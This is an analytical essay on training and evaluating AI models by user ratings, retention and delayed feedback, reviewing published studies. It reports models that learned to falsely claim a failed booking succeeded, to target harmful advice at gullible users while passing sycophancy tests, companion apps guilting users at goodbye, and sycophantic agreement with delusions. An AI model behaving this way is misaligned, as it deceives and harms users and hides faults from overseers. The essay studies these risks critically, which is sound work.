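### Users who reward harmful answers

Training on thumbs-up ratings can reward deception as well as cheerfulness. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models on ratings from users simulated by other AI models. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the error, so it learned to tell them the booking had gone through.

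The researchers then had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped lying but learned to talk people out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A real customer would discover a false booking by the time she reached the airport, but she might never learn that the assistant had put her off to hide a fault. Even a rating collected weeks later might therefore not reflect it.

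In a therapy-like setting, only 2% of the simulated users gave good ratings to an assistant that encouraged harmful habits, such as drug use. Their descriptions implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The result also held when the users weren't described as gullible. Adding standard safety examples did little to prevent this behavior, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. The model scored no worse than before on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

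Suppose the true quality of advice rises by one point for 98% of users and falls by 20 points for the vulnerable 2%, who are still pleased with what they get. Average quality rises by about 0.6 points, and every group's ratings improve. Splitting the results by tenure wouldn't reveal the harm, and neither would splitting them by vulnerability if the company looked only at ratings. The company would have to read a sample of highly rated conversations or find out what happened to the people in them.

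The experiment shows what this kind of training can produce but not how often it happens. The simulated users were crude, and the researchers call one of their four settings unrealistic. They argue, with some justification, that a small minority of real users giving such ratings would be enough to produce the same behavior. The trained models were also small, though the same thing happened with models of up to 27 billion parameters. A real assistant would have to infer who is vulnerable from the conversation or from stored memories. OpenAI says it has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but has no evidence that it does so broadly.

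### Selection that nobody intends

A/B tests might make assistants more flattering even if their training never rewarded flattery. Any update changes a model's behaviour in ways its engineers didn't plan. Some of these side effects may bring people back without helping them, such as agreeing too readily, ending every answer with another question or never recommending a rival product. If managers keep only the versions that raise return visits, these habits will build up over many updates without anyone asking for them.

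A rough calculation shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose a company picks the best of five versions by return visits. The versions differ independently in usefulness and in flattery, and a typical difference in usefulness affects return visits twice as much as a typical difference in flattery. The best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's flattery exceeds the average by

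1.16 × 0.5/√(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.52 standard deviations

The same calculation gives 1.04 for usefulness. Most of the company's gain is real, but each round also adds about half a standard deviation of flattery. If new versions keep varying as much and nothing counteracts the flattery, ten rounds would add about five standard deviations of it. Random measurement error would slow both trends.

There is some evidence for each step. Han and colleagues used their heart predictor on ten versions of Meta's assistant that nobody had trained directly for hearts. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts during live tests, so ordinary updates differ in how much they please people. OpenAI selected HH over other candidates partly because users were more likely to return to it daily. In the experiments on sycophantic answers, participants were more inclined to use the flattering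 model again, though this doesn't show that they would actually return. *Position* (2026), an essay calling for models optimised for well-being, goes further and describes sycophancy as a predictable result of judging models over short horizons.

The GPT-4o episode only partly fits the argument. OpenAI tracked return visits on purpose, so it selected for retention deliberately, and only the flattery was unintended. The flattery also seems to have come from training, and the A/B test failed to stop it. Training probably matters more than testing in most cases, because a test informs one decision per update, whereas Meta's training adjusted its model on the order of 10,000 times. A company worried about flattery should therefore look at its training rewards first.

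Other checks can also catch faults, but only those that someone has thought to measure. HH passed its tests of intelligence and safety because neither covered sycophancy. A longer A/B test might catch it if people tire of flattery. The public reaction to HH suggests that some do, but OpenAI hasn't said whether return visits fell during the few days HH was live.

A company could test the argument using its last 20 A/B tests. It could give the launched version and the runner-up from each test the same set of prompts, then have graders who don't know which is which score them for flattery and needless follow-up questions. If the launched version were more flattering in 15 of the 20 pairs, chance would be an unlikely explanation, since it would produce 15 or more only about 2% of the time.

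## Telling useful return visits from dependence

Measuring retention seems like a way to correct for first-impression bias. People cast preference votes moments after reading an answer, whereas someone still using an assistant in the third month has had time to act on its answers and find out which were wrong. If flattering or overconfident answers let people down, some should leave, and the company's retention figures should fall.

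For this to work, the user has to discover the fault, blame the assistant for it and have somewhere better to go. People also come back for reasons other than good answers. Our bookkeeper might open the same assistant every week for any of these:

| Why she returns | Is she better off? | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| It helps her | Yes | Look at finished work and at errors found later |
| Habit | Perhaps | Ask whether she missed it during a week away |
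| Emotional attachment | It depends what the attachment replaces | Ask whether she can cut down when she wants to |
| It remembers things a rival would have to relearn | Perhaps less than she would be elsewhere | See whether she stays once she can take the memories with her |
| Her problem is still unsolved | No | Count repeated visits about the same question |

People usually have several reasons for returning to an assistant. For *Interpersonalized Affordances*, Eom and Renner (2026) interviewed 20 people who had used AI companions, or general chatbots as companions, for between four months and five years. Participants valued an assistant that was available at 2 a.m., didn't judge them and made them feel heard. One used it to work out whether she was having an asthma attack or an anxiety attack, which sounds like both help and attachment. Over time, some people settled into a routine and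 others drifted away, so use didn't always deepen. Eom and Renner recruited everyone from Reddit forums about AI companions, so people who had tried one and disliked it were unlikely to take part.

### Three visits for one answer

Suppose one assistant settles the question about the van in a single visit. Another gives a vague answer on the first visit, a wrong one on the second, and the right one on the third. If the bookkeeper has four such questions a month, she visits the first assistant four times and the second twelve, so the worse assistant records three times the use for the same four answers.

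Whether this distorts retention depends on the period the company uses. Suppose 1,000 people each have one question every four weeks, and the second assistant's three visits always fall in different weeks. In an average week, 250 people use the first assistant and 750 use the second. Over the four weeks, both assistants have 1,000 active users. The second assistant, which wastes people's time, therefore scores higher than the first on a weekly measure and the same on a monthly one.

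Dividing visits by problems solved would correct this, giving one visit per problem for the first assistant and three for the second. But the company would have to group visits by subject and decide when a problem was solved, which is hard for a chat about someone's marriage. Some repeat visits are also a good sign, as when a person learning Portuguese comes back to the same subject every day because the lessons are working.

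### What it costs to leave

Stored memory makes an assistant more useful and also harder to leave. Suppose the bookkeeper has spent two years telling her assistant about her clients, and would need ten hours to explain it all to a rival assistant. If the rival would save her one hour a month, she would need ten months to recover the time she spent switching. She may well stay, especially if she expects a better model from her current supplier before then.

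The longer a user stays with an assistant, the harder it is to leave, because the user tells it more each month. A company could therefore let its service to long-standing users get worse, until leaving was worth the trouble, without losing them. It could spend the money saved on attracting newcomers, who have nothing stored and can choose any assistant. Retention would then stay high, although people expect it to fall when existing users are neglected.

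Some users may stay with a product because their saved memories are hard to move. A company could test this by letting a random group of users export their memories in a form that rivals can read. If more of that group left than of the other users, some of the others were staying for that reason. If not, the memories were probably not why users stayed.

### Heavy use and well-being

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied whether heavy ChatGPT users are worse off. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) reports a survey of voice mode users that drew 4,076 responses in November 2024. Of these, 1,743 came from "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of voice mode on at least one day, and 2,333 came from randomly chosen voice users. The two groups gave similar answers. Power users were slightly more likely to think of ChatGPT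 as a friend, but only a minority of either group did. The survey invitation was an optional pop-up, so the results describe people who were willing to respond.

Differences among the heavy users were larger. The researchers ran automated classifiers over the conversations of about 6,000 power users, looking for signs such as affection or requests for emotional support. Most people almost never showed a given sign, but the top tenth showed it regularly, and a few people showed it in more than half of their conversations. An average over all heavy users would hide this group.

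The same teams then ran a trial, recruiting 2,539 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days in return for $100. Of these, 981 finished. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three versions (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and one of three tasks (personal topics, practical topics or no set topic), which made nine groups with about 109 finishers in each.

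*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) found no significant effect of the chatbot's version or the task on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. But participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in.

The researchers randomised the version and the task, but not the amount of use, so the link between heavy use and worse outcomes is a correlation, and either could cause the other. Phang and colleagues found that the heaviest users came to socialise less and reported more dependence as the study went on, so loneliness at the start isn't the whole explanation. Still, a person whose relationship ended in the second week might have talked to ChatGPT more and seen friends less for that reason alone.

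Overall, participants were less lonely and socialised less at the end of the month than at the start. Every group used ChatGPT, so there is no way to tell what would have happened without it.

Phang and colleagues report an apparently more favourable result that needs the same care. People assigned to either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people assigned to text, once the analysis adjusted for how long each person used it. But the assignment may itself affect how long people spend. If the engaging voice tempted lonely people into an hour a day, while only people with long essays to write spent an hour a day on text, comparing the hour-a-day users would mean comparing different kinds of people, and random assignment would no longer make the comparison fair. Comparing the groups without the adjustment is safer, and that comparison showed no difference in loneliness or dependence.

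A product team that sees time per user rise can't conclude that it has harmed anyone, but it has no reason to count the extra time as a benefit either.

### A year later

To find out whether use itself does harm, researchers would have to assign some people to use an assistant more than others. An experiment in the summer of 2024 did this on a small scale. For five weeks, 89 people talked to an AI assistant for at least ten minutes a day about matters such as stress and personal struggles, while 60 others carried on as usual. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, followed up with both groups a year later. Among the 114 who responded, they measured problematic use, meaning use that a person finds hard to control and interferes with the rest of life.

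The two groups didn't differ reliably in problematic use, loneliness or dependence. That is mildly reassuring about five weeks of assigned use, but with 69 people in one group and 45 in the other, the study would often have missed differences smaller than about half a standard deviation.

Suh and colleagues then pooled the groups and found that people who had reported stronger motives for using AI in 2024 had more problematic use in 2025. This held for all four motives they measured: escape, company, entertainment and getting things done. Problematic use correlated more strongly with using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties (0.69) than with how often people used it (0.44). Squaring these correlations shows that emotional use on its own accounts for about 48% of the variation in problematic use, and frequency for about 19%. A company that tracked only visits would therefore be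 relying on the weaker indicator of problematic use.

The comparison probably overstates the link between emotional use and problematic use, because people reported both in the same survey and the problematic-use questions partly measure emotional use, such as turning to AI to relieve anxiety. The survey also can't show which came first.

Problematic use was rare. The average score was 1.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and only seven people scored above the midpoint. Those who dropped out after the original experiment were younger, more impulsive and more likely to have reported a mental-health condition (74%, against 47% of those who stayed), so the follow-up may have lost some of the people most at risk. The results show small differences among people who mostly had no problem and may not apply to someone who can't stop.

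### Coming back for agreement

A single conversation can also change whether someone intends to return. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers had told the chatbot to treat the person's conduct either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as the opposite.

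People who got the agreeable version rated themselves as more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, or 25%. They were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, but 13% more inclined to use the chatbot again. Two further experiments with invented conflicts brought the total to 2,405 people and found larger effects on how right people felt and how willing they were to repair the relationship. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 50% of participants apologised or admitted fault after agreeable replies, compared with 75% after critical ones.

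If people act as they said they would, retention would be higher for the chatbot that left them less willing to make up with a friend. But the researchers only asked people whether they would return, and an intention stated after one conversation is a poor guide to whether someone will still be using a chatbot in the third month. The experiments also had no neutral chatbot, so the 13% gap may owe as much to dislike of the critical version, which told people their conduct was morally unacceptable, as to enjoyment of the agreeable one. The researchers did try neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval.

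The critical advice was not necessarily right. The invented conflicts came from an online forum where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, so agreeing with the writer went against a broad consensus. In the live chats, only the participant knew what had happened. Some participants may have been in the right, in which case an apology would not have been an improvement.

### Chatbots that won't say goodbye

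Companion apps sell a continuing relationship with an artificial character, and they can try to prolong a conversation when the user says goodbye. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular apps respond. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with the companion before saying goodbye. The companions used an emotional tactic to keep the user there in 37% of 1,200 farewells. Some replies tried to make the user feel guilty, as in "You're leaving already?", and others hinted at something the user would miss.

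How often real users encounter these tactics depends on how often they say goodbye. Users said goodbye in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations on Flourish, a well-being app, and in 23.2% of 2,650 on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. If people on the tested apps behave similarly, between 4% and 9% of conversations would include one of these tactics. But goodbyes were more common in longer conversations and appeared in more than half of the longest ones. At that rate, nearly 19% of conversations would include a tactic, so the most involved users would encounter them most often.

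In experiments with 3,300 American adults, manipulative replies to a user's goodbye increased activity afterward by up to 14 times, though from a low base, because most people leave after saying goodbye. People stayed out of anger and curiosity rather than enjoyment. The tactics also made them more inclined to quit the app and criticize it, especially when the language was needy or coercive.

Retention would be a better guide to manipulative farewells than a short-term metric. A company that rewarded longer sessions would keep using them. If it tracked users for three months instead, it might see them leave and drop the tactic. However, the farewell study measured whether users intended to quit, and the sycophancy experiments measured whether they intended to return, so neither result has yet been confirmed with retention data.

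### Harm that users approve of

Retention can reveal a fault that annoys users, but it is much less likely to reveal one they like. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such faults in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. An automated system flagged conversations that could distort the user's picture of reality, replace their moral judgement with the assistant's, or lead them to act against their own values. The researchers, some of whom work at Anthropic, call this risk "disempowerment potential".

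Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Including moderate cases, the rate reached about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and was much lower in technical ones. In some of the worst examples, Claude agreed with users who believed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting them. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages for users and told them how many hours to wait before sending them.

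In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got thumbs-up more often than average. These ratings come only from people who chose to give them, so they may not represent all users. The classifiers also make mistakes, and "potential" doesn't mean that harm occurred. Someone who asks for help wording a message may know exactly what she wants to say.

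Some users did report harm, though. In one group of about 50 conversations, people had sent messages that Claude drafted, and many regretted it at once. One wrote "it wasn't me". Ratings collected a day later would have reflected that regret. In another group of about 50, people came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories, and some ended relationships or lost money as a result. Most of them still believed the theories and expressed no regret. They would probably have rated the assistant well even a month later, and they had every reason to return to it.

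The study examined conversations one at a time and doesn't report whether these users came back more often than others. In Meta's experiment with hearts, new users who gave more of them were more likely to stay, which suggests that approval and return visits go together. Sharma and colleagues also say the high ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer to someone else. If so, the ratings aren't mistaken first impressions that users would correct over time.

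### The dispute over GPT-4o

When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it had to decide what it owed the model's devoted existing users. It had earlier brought the model back for paying subscribers after complaints about GPT-5. In late January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Subscribers protested again, many under the slogan "keep4o", but the company went ahead.

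OpenAI's case rested partly on its statement that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that meant 0.1% of the roughly 800 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in late 2025, it was about 800,000 people. But only subscribers could choose GPT-4o. With about 50 million subscribers, 800,000 people would be 1.6% of them, which is still a small minority but sixteen times the share OpenAI gave.

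The protesters argued that they had used the product for a long time, knew what they liked and were paying for it. Some relied on GPT-4o for fiction or company, and for them a newer model with better test scores was no substitute. On this view, a company that takes away what its most loyal customers chose is failing existing users, even if other users benefit.

But part of what users liked about GPT-4o may have been bad for some of them. During the first dispute, Altman wrote that heavy reliance on ChatGPT was fine if people were making progress towards their own goals and were more satisfied with life, but not if they wanted to use it less and felt they couldn't. That seems the right distinction. However, people in both groups would open GPT-4o every day and protest at losing it, so neither the usage figures nor the protests could show how many people were in each.

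Users' distress when a model changes doesn't distinguish useful return visits from dependence. In the survey by Phang and colleagues, power users said they would be slightly more upset than other users by a change in the model's voice or personality. Both a novelist who loses a reliable collaborator and someone who loses her only confidant have reason to be upset.

OpenAI could have learned more by staggering the retirement. If it had removed GPT-4o for a random half of the model's remaining users in February and for the other half in May, it could have asked both groups in April about their work, their sleep and how much they saw other people. Better results among those who had lost the model would have been good evidence for removing it, while worse results would have supported the protesters' case much more strongly than a count of signatures.

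### What a return visit proves

The protesters' argument is also the best general case for retention. Users know their own needs better than a company does, and certainly better than a researcher reading transcripts. Someone who talks to a chatbot every night may have no one else awake to talk to. Returning also takes time, and often money, so it is stronger evidence than a thumbs-up. Leaving is easy because several good assistants are free and trying another takes a minute. If people with that much choice keep coming back, a critic needs a good reason to say they shouldn't.

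*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models people who use online media as having two sets of preferences. One is impulsive and affects whether they carry on from moment to moment. The other is considered and reflects what they want on the whole. A company sees only what people do, which is a mix of the two. So even a company that sincerely wants to make its users happy can go wrong if it treats every extra minute as a sign of happiness.

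A simplified version, with invented numbers, shows how. Suppose the first exchange of each visit settles the bookkeeper's question and is worth 10 points to her. After every exchange there is a chance p that an impulse keeps her there for another, perhaps because the assistant ends with an intriguing question. Each extra exchange costs her one point in lost time. The average visit then has 1/(1 − p) exchanges, and her benefit is

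10 − (1/(1 − p) − 1) = 11 − 1/(1 − p)

| Chance of staying for another exchange | Exchanges per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 9 |
| 80% | 5 | 6 |
| 90% | 10 | 1 |
| 95% | 20 | −9 |

As the assistant becomes harder to put down, her use rises from 2 exchanges to 10, while her benefit falls from 9 points to 1. She keeps coming back because, on reflection, she still finds each visit slightly worthwhile. At 95% she no longer does, and she deletes the app. Kleinberg and colleagues found the same pattern in their full model, where changes to a platform steadily raise engagement until users abruptly quit.

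Until that point, her retention is perfect. The company could infer from it that she gets more from the assistant than from going without, but not whether she gets 9 points or 1.

Free rivals improve on this. If another assistant would give her 7 points and moving to it costs her the equivalent of 2 points a visit, she will leave once her benefit drops below 5. In general, a user who understands her options stays as long as

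her benefit ≥ the best rival's benefit − the cost of switching

The ease of leaving protects users, as defenders of retention argue, but only up to a point. Stored memories and emotional attachment make it harder to switch, so users will stay for less benefit, and both tend to grow the longer someone uses an assistant. A newcomer with nothing stored would leave at just under 7 points, whereas the bookkeeper stays until the benefit falls to 5. Rivals also protect her less if they tune their assistants to the same signals. If every assistant on the market ends each answer with one more intriguing question, she has nowhere better to go, and every company will count her as a loyal user.

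The model was built for media feeds, which have no natural end, so it fits less well when someone asks a question about a van, which can be settled. Impulse probably explains few of the return visits of a programmer whose code either runs or doesn't, so retention is a fairly good measure for her. Retention is weakest as a measure for late-night conversations about a quarrel or a suspicion, where nothing marks the problem as solved and the user may enjoy an answer that makes it worse.

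## Asking users again after they have acted on an answer

Retention figures show that a user came back, but not whether the last answer was any good. A company can learn more by asking her to rate the answer after she has acted on it or learned the outcome. Delayed ratings address the criticism that metrics give too much weight to first judgements. They don't settle whose judgements count, because a company could still collect them only from people in their first month.

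### How to collect a delayed rating

The company draws a random sample of conversations likely to lead to action, such as those about purchases, code, travel or tax. If it wants to compare newcomers with long-standing users, it should sample each group separately so that both samples are large enough. It asks users for a first rating at the time of the conversation and stores it.

How long a company should wait before asking again depends on when the user learns the outcome. A programmer knows within the hour whether the code runs, a traveller can judge the advice after the trip, and a bookkeeper may wait months to hear from the tax office. Users who are asked too early can only repeat their first impression, and those asked too late may not remember what they did. For slow tasks, the company can ask twice, first whether the user acted on the answer and later, when the result should be known,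 how it turned out.

The follow-up should show the user the original question and answer, but not their first rating, which they might repeat just to be consistent. It should ask whether they used the answer, what happened and who else helped before asking for a new rating. Users who never acted on the answer have no outcome to report, so the company should count them separately. It should then compare each user's first and second ratings.

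*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that worked much like this. In it, 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. About 95% came back two to three weeks later, when 75.6% of those who had sought personal advice and 59.5% of the control group said they had followed the advice they were given. The personal advice had no lasting effect on well-being compared with the chat about hobbies. If the researchers had asked only whether people followed the advice, about three-quarters of the personal conversations would have looked successful.

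### A browser extension that asks twice

Paid volunteers reply when a researcher writes to them, but following people through their ordinary use of a chatbot is harder. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a Chrome extension called BITE to do this. When someone discusses one of nine topics with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, a pop-up prompts them to rate qualities such as accuracy and trustworthiness. BITE then monitors the person's Gmail and prompts them for the same ratings again when a related message arrives, such as a hotel booking.

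BITE treats an email as related if it is on the same topic and

words in both texts / words in either text > 0.5

counting each different word once. This rule misses a lot. If a conversation contains 300 different words and a booking email contains 100, the score can't exceed 100/300, even if every word of the email also appears in the conversation. A matching email doesn't prove that the person took the chatbot's advice either, as the researchers acknowledge.

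The researchers built the extension and tested it on eight people for two weeks. They also propose adding delayed ratings to the tests developers use to evaluate models. They imagine models that adapt as users' judgements change, but they have not trained a model on the ratings.

BITE captured 182 conversations, more than two-thirds of them about homework. It collected both ratings for 71 of the conversations, on average 44 hours apart. Trust ratings fell in 32 cases and rose in 8, while accuracy ratings fell in 20 and rose in 3. Of the five qualities the researchers tested, only trust showed a statistically significant change (p = 0.045). Five independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about 23% of the time.

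The changes may also have come from very few people. All 29 changes in clarity were downward, yet the p-value was 0.068, which is what the researchers' test gives when four people all move in the same direction. The trial shows that the method can detect changes of mind, but it's too small to show how common they are.

Some of those changes were the kind a delayed rating is meant to catch. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, and one of them replied that it had been repealed. After a conversation about a school project, another participant checked several papers and then raised the scores for relevance and accuracy.

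Hindsight bias can also change a rating, because people who know how something turned out tend to believe they saw it coming. Gebreegziabher and colleagues say they can't separate this bias from better judgement. Asking the first time may also affect the second answer. One participant said the repeated surveys had made her more aware of how readily the chatbot affirmed her. A company can test for this effect by asking a random group only once, at the later date, and comparing their ratings with everyone else's second ratings.

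Following up with people also takes away some of their privacy. BITE kept browsing history on the user's device and, at the second rating, asked permission to share the part between the conversation and the email. Three of the eight participants wanted finer control, such as approving individual web addresses. A company can often avoid collecting this history by asking the user directly. For example, it can ask the bookkeeper whether the tax office accepted a figure instead of reading her email. It should also keep the subject of the conversation out of the notification, because someone else might see it and the subject could be as private as the user's marriage.

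### When most people don't reply

A company asks 1,000 users about an answer a month later. Of these, 400 reply, and 280 of them (70%) say they are satisfied. The true share of satisfied users is 28% (280/1,000) if none of the other 600 are satisfied and 88% (880/1,000) if all of them are. Without assumptions about the people who didn't reply, it could be anywhere in between. The usual margin of error, about 4.5 points either side of 70%, doesn't cover this uncertainty, because it treats the 400 as a random sample.

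The range is always as wide as the share of people who didn't reply, here 60 points. The extremes are unlikely, and some conclusions hold across much of the range. For example, most of the 1,000 people are satisfied if more than 220 (about 37%) of the 600 who didn't reply are satisfied.

The first ratings can help to fill the gap. Suppose they look like this:

| First judgement | Asked | Replied later | Satisfied later |
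|---|---|---|---|
| Liked the answer | 700 | 350 | 270 |
| Didn't like it | 300 | 50 | 10 |

Among the 400 users who replied later, satisfaction fell by 17.5 points, from 87.5% (350 users) at first to 70%. The overall figures hide this fall because 70% of all users liked the answer at first. If the people who didn't reply feel the same as those who gave the same first rating and did reply, 540 of the 700 users who liked the answer at first and 60 of the 300 who didn't are satisfied. That makes 60% overall, ten points below the figure the company would have reported.

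That estimate still depends on an assumption. The company can replace much of it with data by choosing 100 of the missing 600 at random and trying harder to reach them, by phone or with a payment. If 80 answer and 40 are satisfied, then between 40 and 60 of the 100 are satisfied, depending on the 20 who didn't answer. If the same range holds for all 600, the overall share of satisfied users is between 52% and 64%, with about six points of sampling error on either side.

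Real surveys can lose this many people. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports a survey of 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to artificial characters, of whom 439 (37.1%) answered again about a year later. The researchers used a Heckman correction, which estimates how likely each person was to reply and adjusts the results accordingly, but this too rests on assumptions about why people drop out. Of those who answered again, 108 no longer used chatbots. A company that asked for ratings only inside its own app would miss people like them, so it should also ask by email.

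### Training on simulated hindsight

A developer may not be able to wait months for delayed ratings to train a model on. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, simulated the outcomes instead. They built a marketplace in which each customer chose between three products, such as televisions, and had one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution. The shop's chatbot could see each product's price and eight features, but the customer had to ask about the features.

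A larger AI model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customer. It consulted the chatbots of two shops, decided what to buy, if anything, and chose the shop whose service it preferred. With immediate feedback, it chose between the shops based only on the conversations. With hindsight, it was first shown whether its purchase met the requirement. The researchers used 10,000 of these choices for training in each task.

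They trained Llama-3-8B by two methods and tried both immediate and hindsight feedback with each. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) relies on a reward model, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without one and makes the chatbot more likely to give the kind of answer that was preferred. With both methods, immediate feedback widened the gap between user satisfaction and benefit, and hindsight feedback reduced it.

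To measure benefit, Liang and colleagues defined a customer's "true utility" as

- 0 if she buys nothing
- −1 if her purchase doesn't meet the requirement
- the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid, if it does

If the cheapest 8K television costs $1,438 and she pays $1,860 for another one, her utility is 0.77.

The gap was large for the older Llama-2-7B. When it was trained with PPO on immediate feedback, simulated customers rated it 0.97 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1, but their true utility averaged −0.71. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so at least 71% of customers must have bought something that didn't meet their requirement. When it was trained on hindsight feedback instead, the average rating was 0.41 and the average utility 0.18.

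The researchers then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B, both trained by DPO, on 200 people. Each person took part in one of ten shopping scenarios, and half used each version. They could ask about the price or the feature they needed, and read answers the model had written in advance. They then decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers then chose whether to keep or return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

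| Feedback used in training | First rating | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings were practically tied, so a company that relied on them would have had no reason to choose the better model. When users rated the answers again after seeing the outcome, they scored the hindsight version more than a point higher.

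Liang and colleagues set a strict significance threshold of 0.001. By that standard, the hindsight version had significantly higher later ratings (p = 4 × 10⁻⁸), higher true utility (p = 4 × 10⁻⁸) and less regret (p = 5 × 10⁻⁵) than the other version. Satisfaction with the other version fell significantly (p = 4 × 10⁻⁹), while ratings of the hindsight version showed no detectable change (p = 0.90). First ratings were significantly correlated with true utility for the hindsight version (p = 5 × 10⁻⁴) but not for the other (p = 0.47).

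These p-values probably overstate the certainty, because ten people read each set of prepared answers and one misleading set could lower all ten ratings. But the hindsight version did consistently better across scenarios, so a single bad set doesn't explain the result. The larger limitation is that participants spent no money of their own and learned the outcome within minutes, so they had no time to forget the advice and the researchers didn't have to follow up to get a reply.

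Ratings given in hindsight also can't reflect what the customer never learns. In one simulated case, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the shop had one for $950 and another for $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight offered her only the $950 one. It had the racks she wanted, so she had no reason to complain, although she paid $180 more than she needed to. In the human study, people who bought nothing also learned nothing new, so their second rating couldn't reveal that a chatbot had discouraged them from buying a suitable product.

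### When the simulator is wrong

A customer who rates a conversation immediately is rating what she expects to happen, and the chatbot has shaped her expectations, so exaggerating can raise its score. Scoring the chatbot on simulated outcomes can help, even when they are inaccurate, because they don't depend on what it claimed.

Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 to the customer, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. If the chatbot tells her there is a probability q that it is suitable, and she believes this, she expects a benefit of

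q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1

The chatbot gets the best immediate rating by claiming that q is 1, whatever the truth. When the user rates with hindsight, her rating depends on s, the simulator's probability, and buying is worth 2s − 1 on average.

In this example, the simulator's error does harm only when it changes which advice scores best. If the true probability is 30% and the simulator estimates 40%, buying scores −0.2 instead of −0.4, and the chatbot still learns to advise against it. If the simulator estimates 60%, buying scores +0.2, and the chatbot learns to recommend a television that will usually disappoint.

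Liang and colleagues tested a weaker simulator by replacing the 70-billion-parameter model with the chatbot's own seven-billion-parameter one. With PPO, true utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate feedback. They also checked the larger model against people, with 30 participants judging each of ten scenarios. The majority preferred the same shop as the model in all ten. That is encouraging, but a model that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would still match it in all ten about once in 20 attempts.

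A consistent error is more dangerous than a random one. If the simulator gives every expensive television 8K resolution, the chatbot can learn to recommend expensive televisions, and more training would strengthen the habit. A developer could catch this by comparing a few hundred simulated outcomes with real delayed ratings. *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?* (2026) takes up the related problem of measuring which simulator errors reach the model in training and choosing which simulated results to check when real checks are scarce.

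Simulations also have to run far enough into the future. Liang and colleagues derive a limit on how much a rater can miss by judging early. If each week's benefit counts for γ times as much as the previous week's, a rater who judges after N weeks misses at most a fraction γ^(N+1) of the full range of possible benefit. With γ = 0.9, the limit is 59% after four weeks and 11% after twenty. These are worst cases, and most of the benefit of a recipe or a working program arrives much sooner.

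Simulation has an advantage over real follow-ups when luck affects the outcome. If one piece of advice works for 90% of people and another for 60%, a single user's rating is weak evidence of which is better, because it depends on whether the advice happened to work for that user. A company needs about 30 outcomes for each to have a good chance of telling them apart. A simulator can run the same case 30 times, whereas a company using real ratings has to find 30 users whose situations are similar enough to compare.

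### When users are wrong about the outcome

People can misjudge how much AI helped them even after they have finished a job. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, which reports a trial run by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on software projects where they had worked for an average of five years. Nearly every task was randomly assigned, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI.

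The developers predicted that AI would cut their time on tasks by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI.

The developers predicted fairly well how long each task would take, with a correlation of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times. The "measured" times were also self-reported, though the researchers had screen recordings to compare many of them with. The developers misjudged how much difference AI made. They did each task only once, either with AI or without, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way. Companies collecting delayed ratings should therefore ask users how long a job took, not how much time the assistant saved. An A/B test can then show whether one version saves more time than another.

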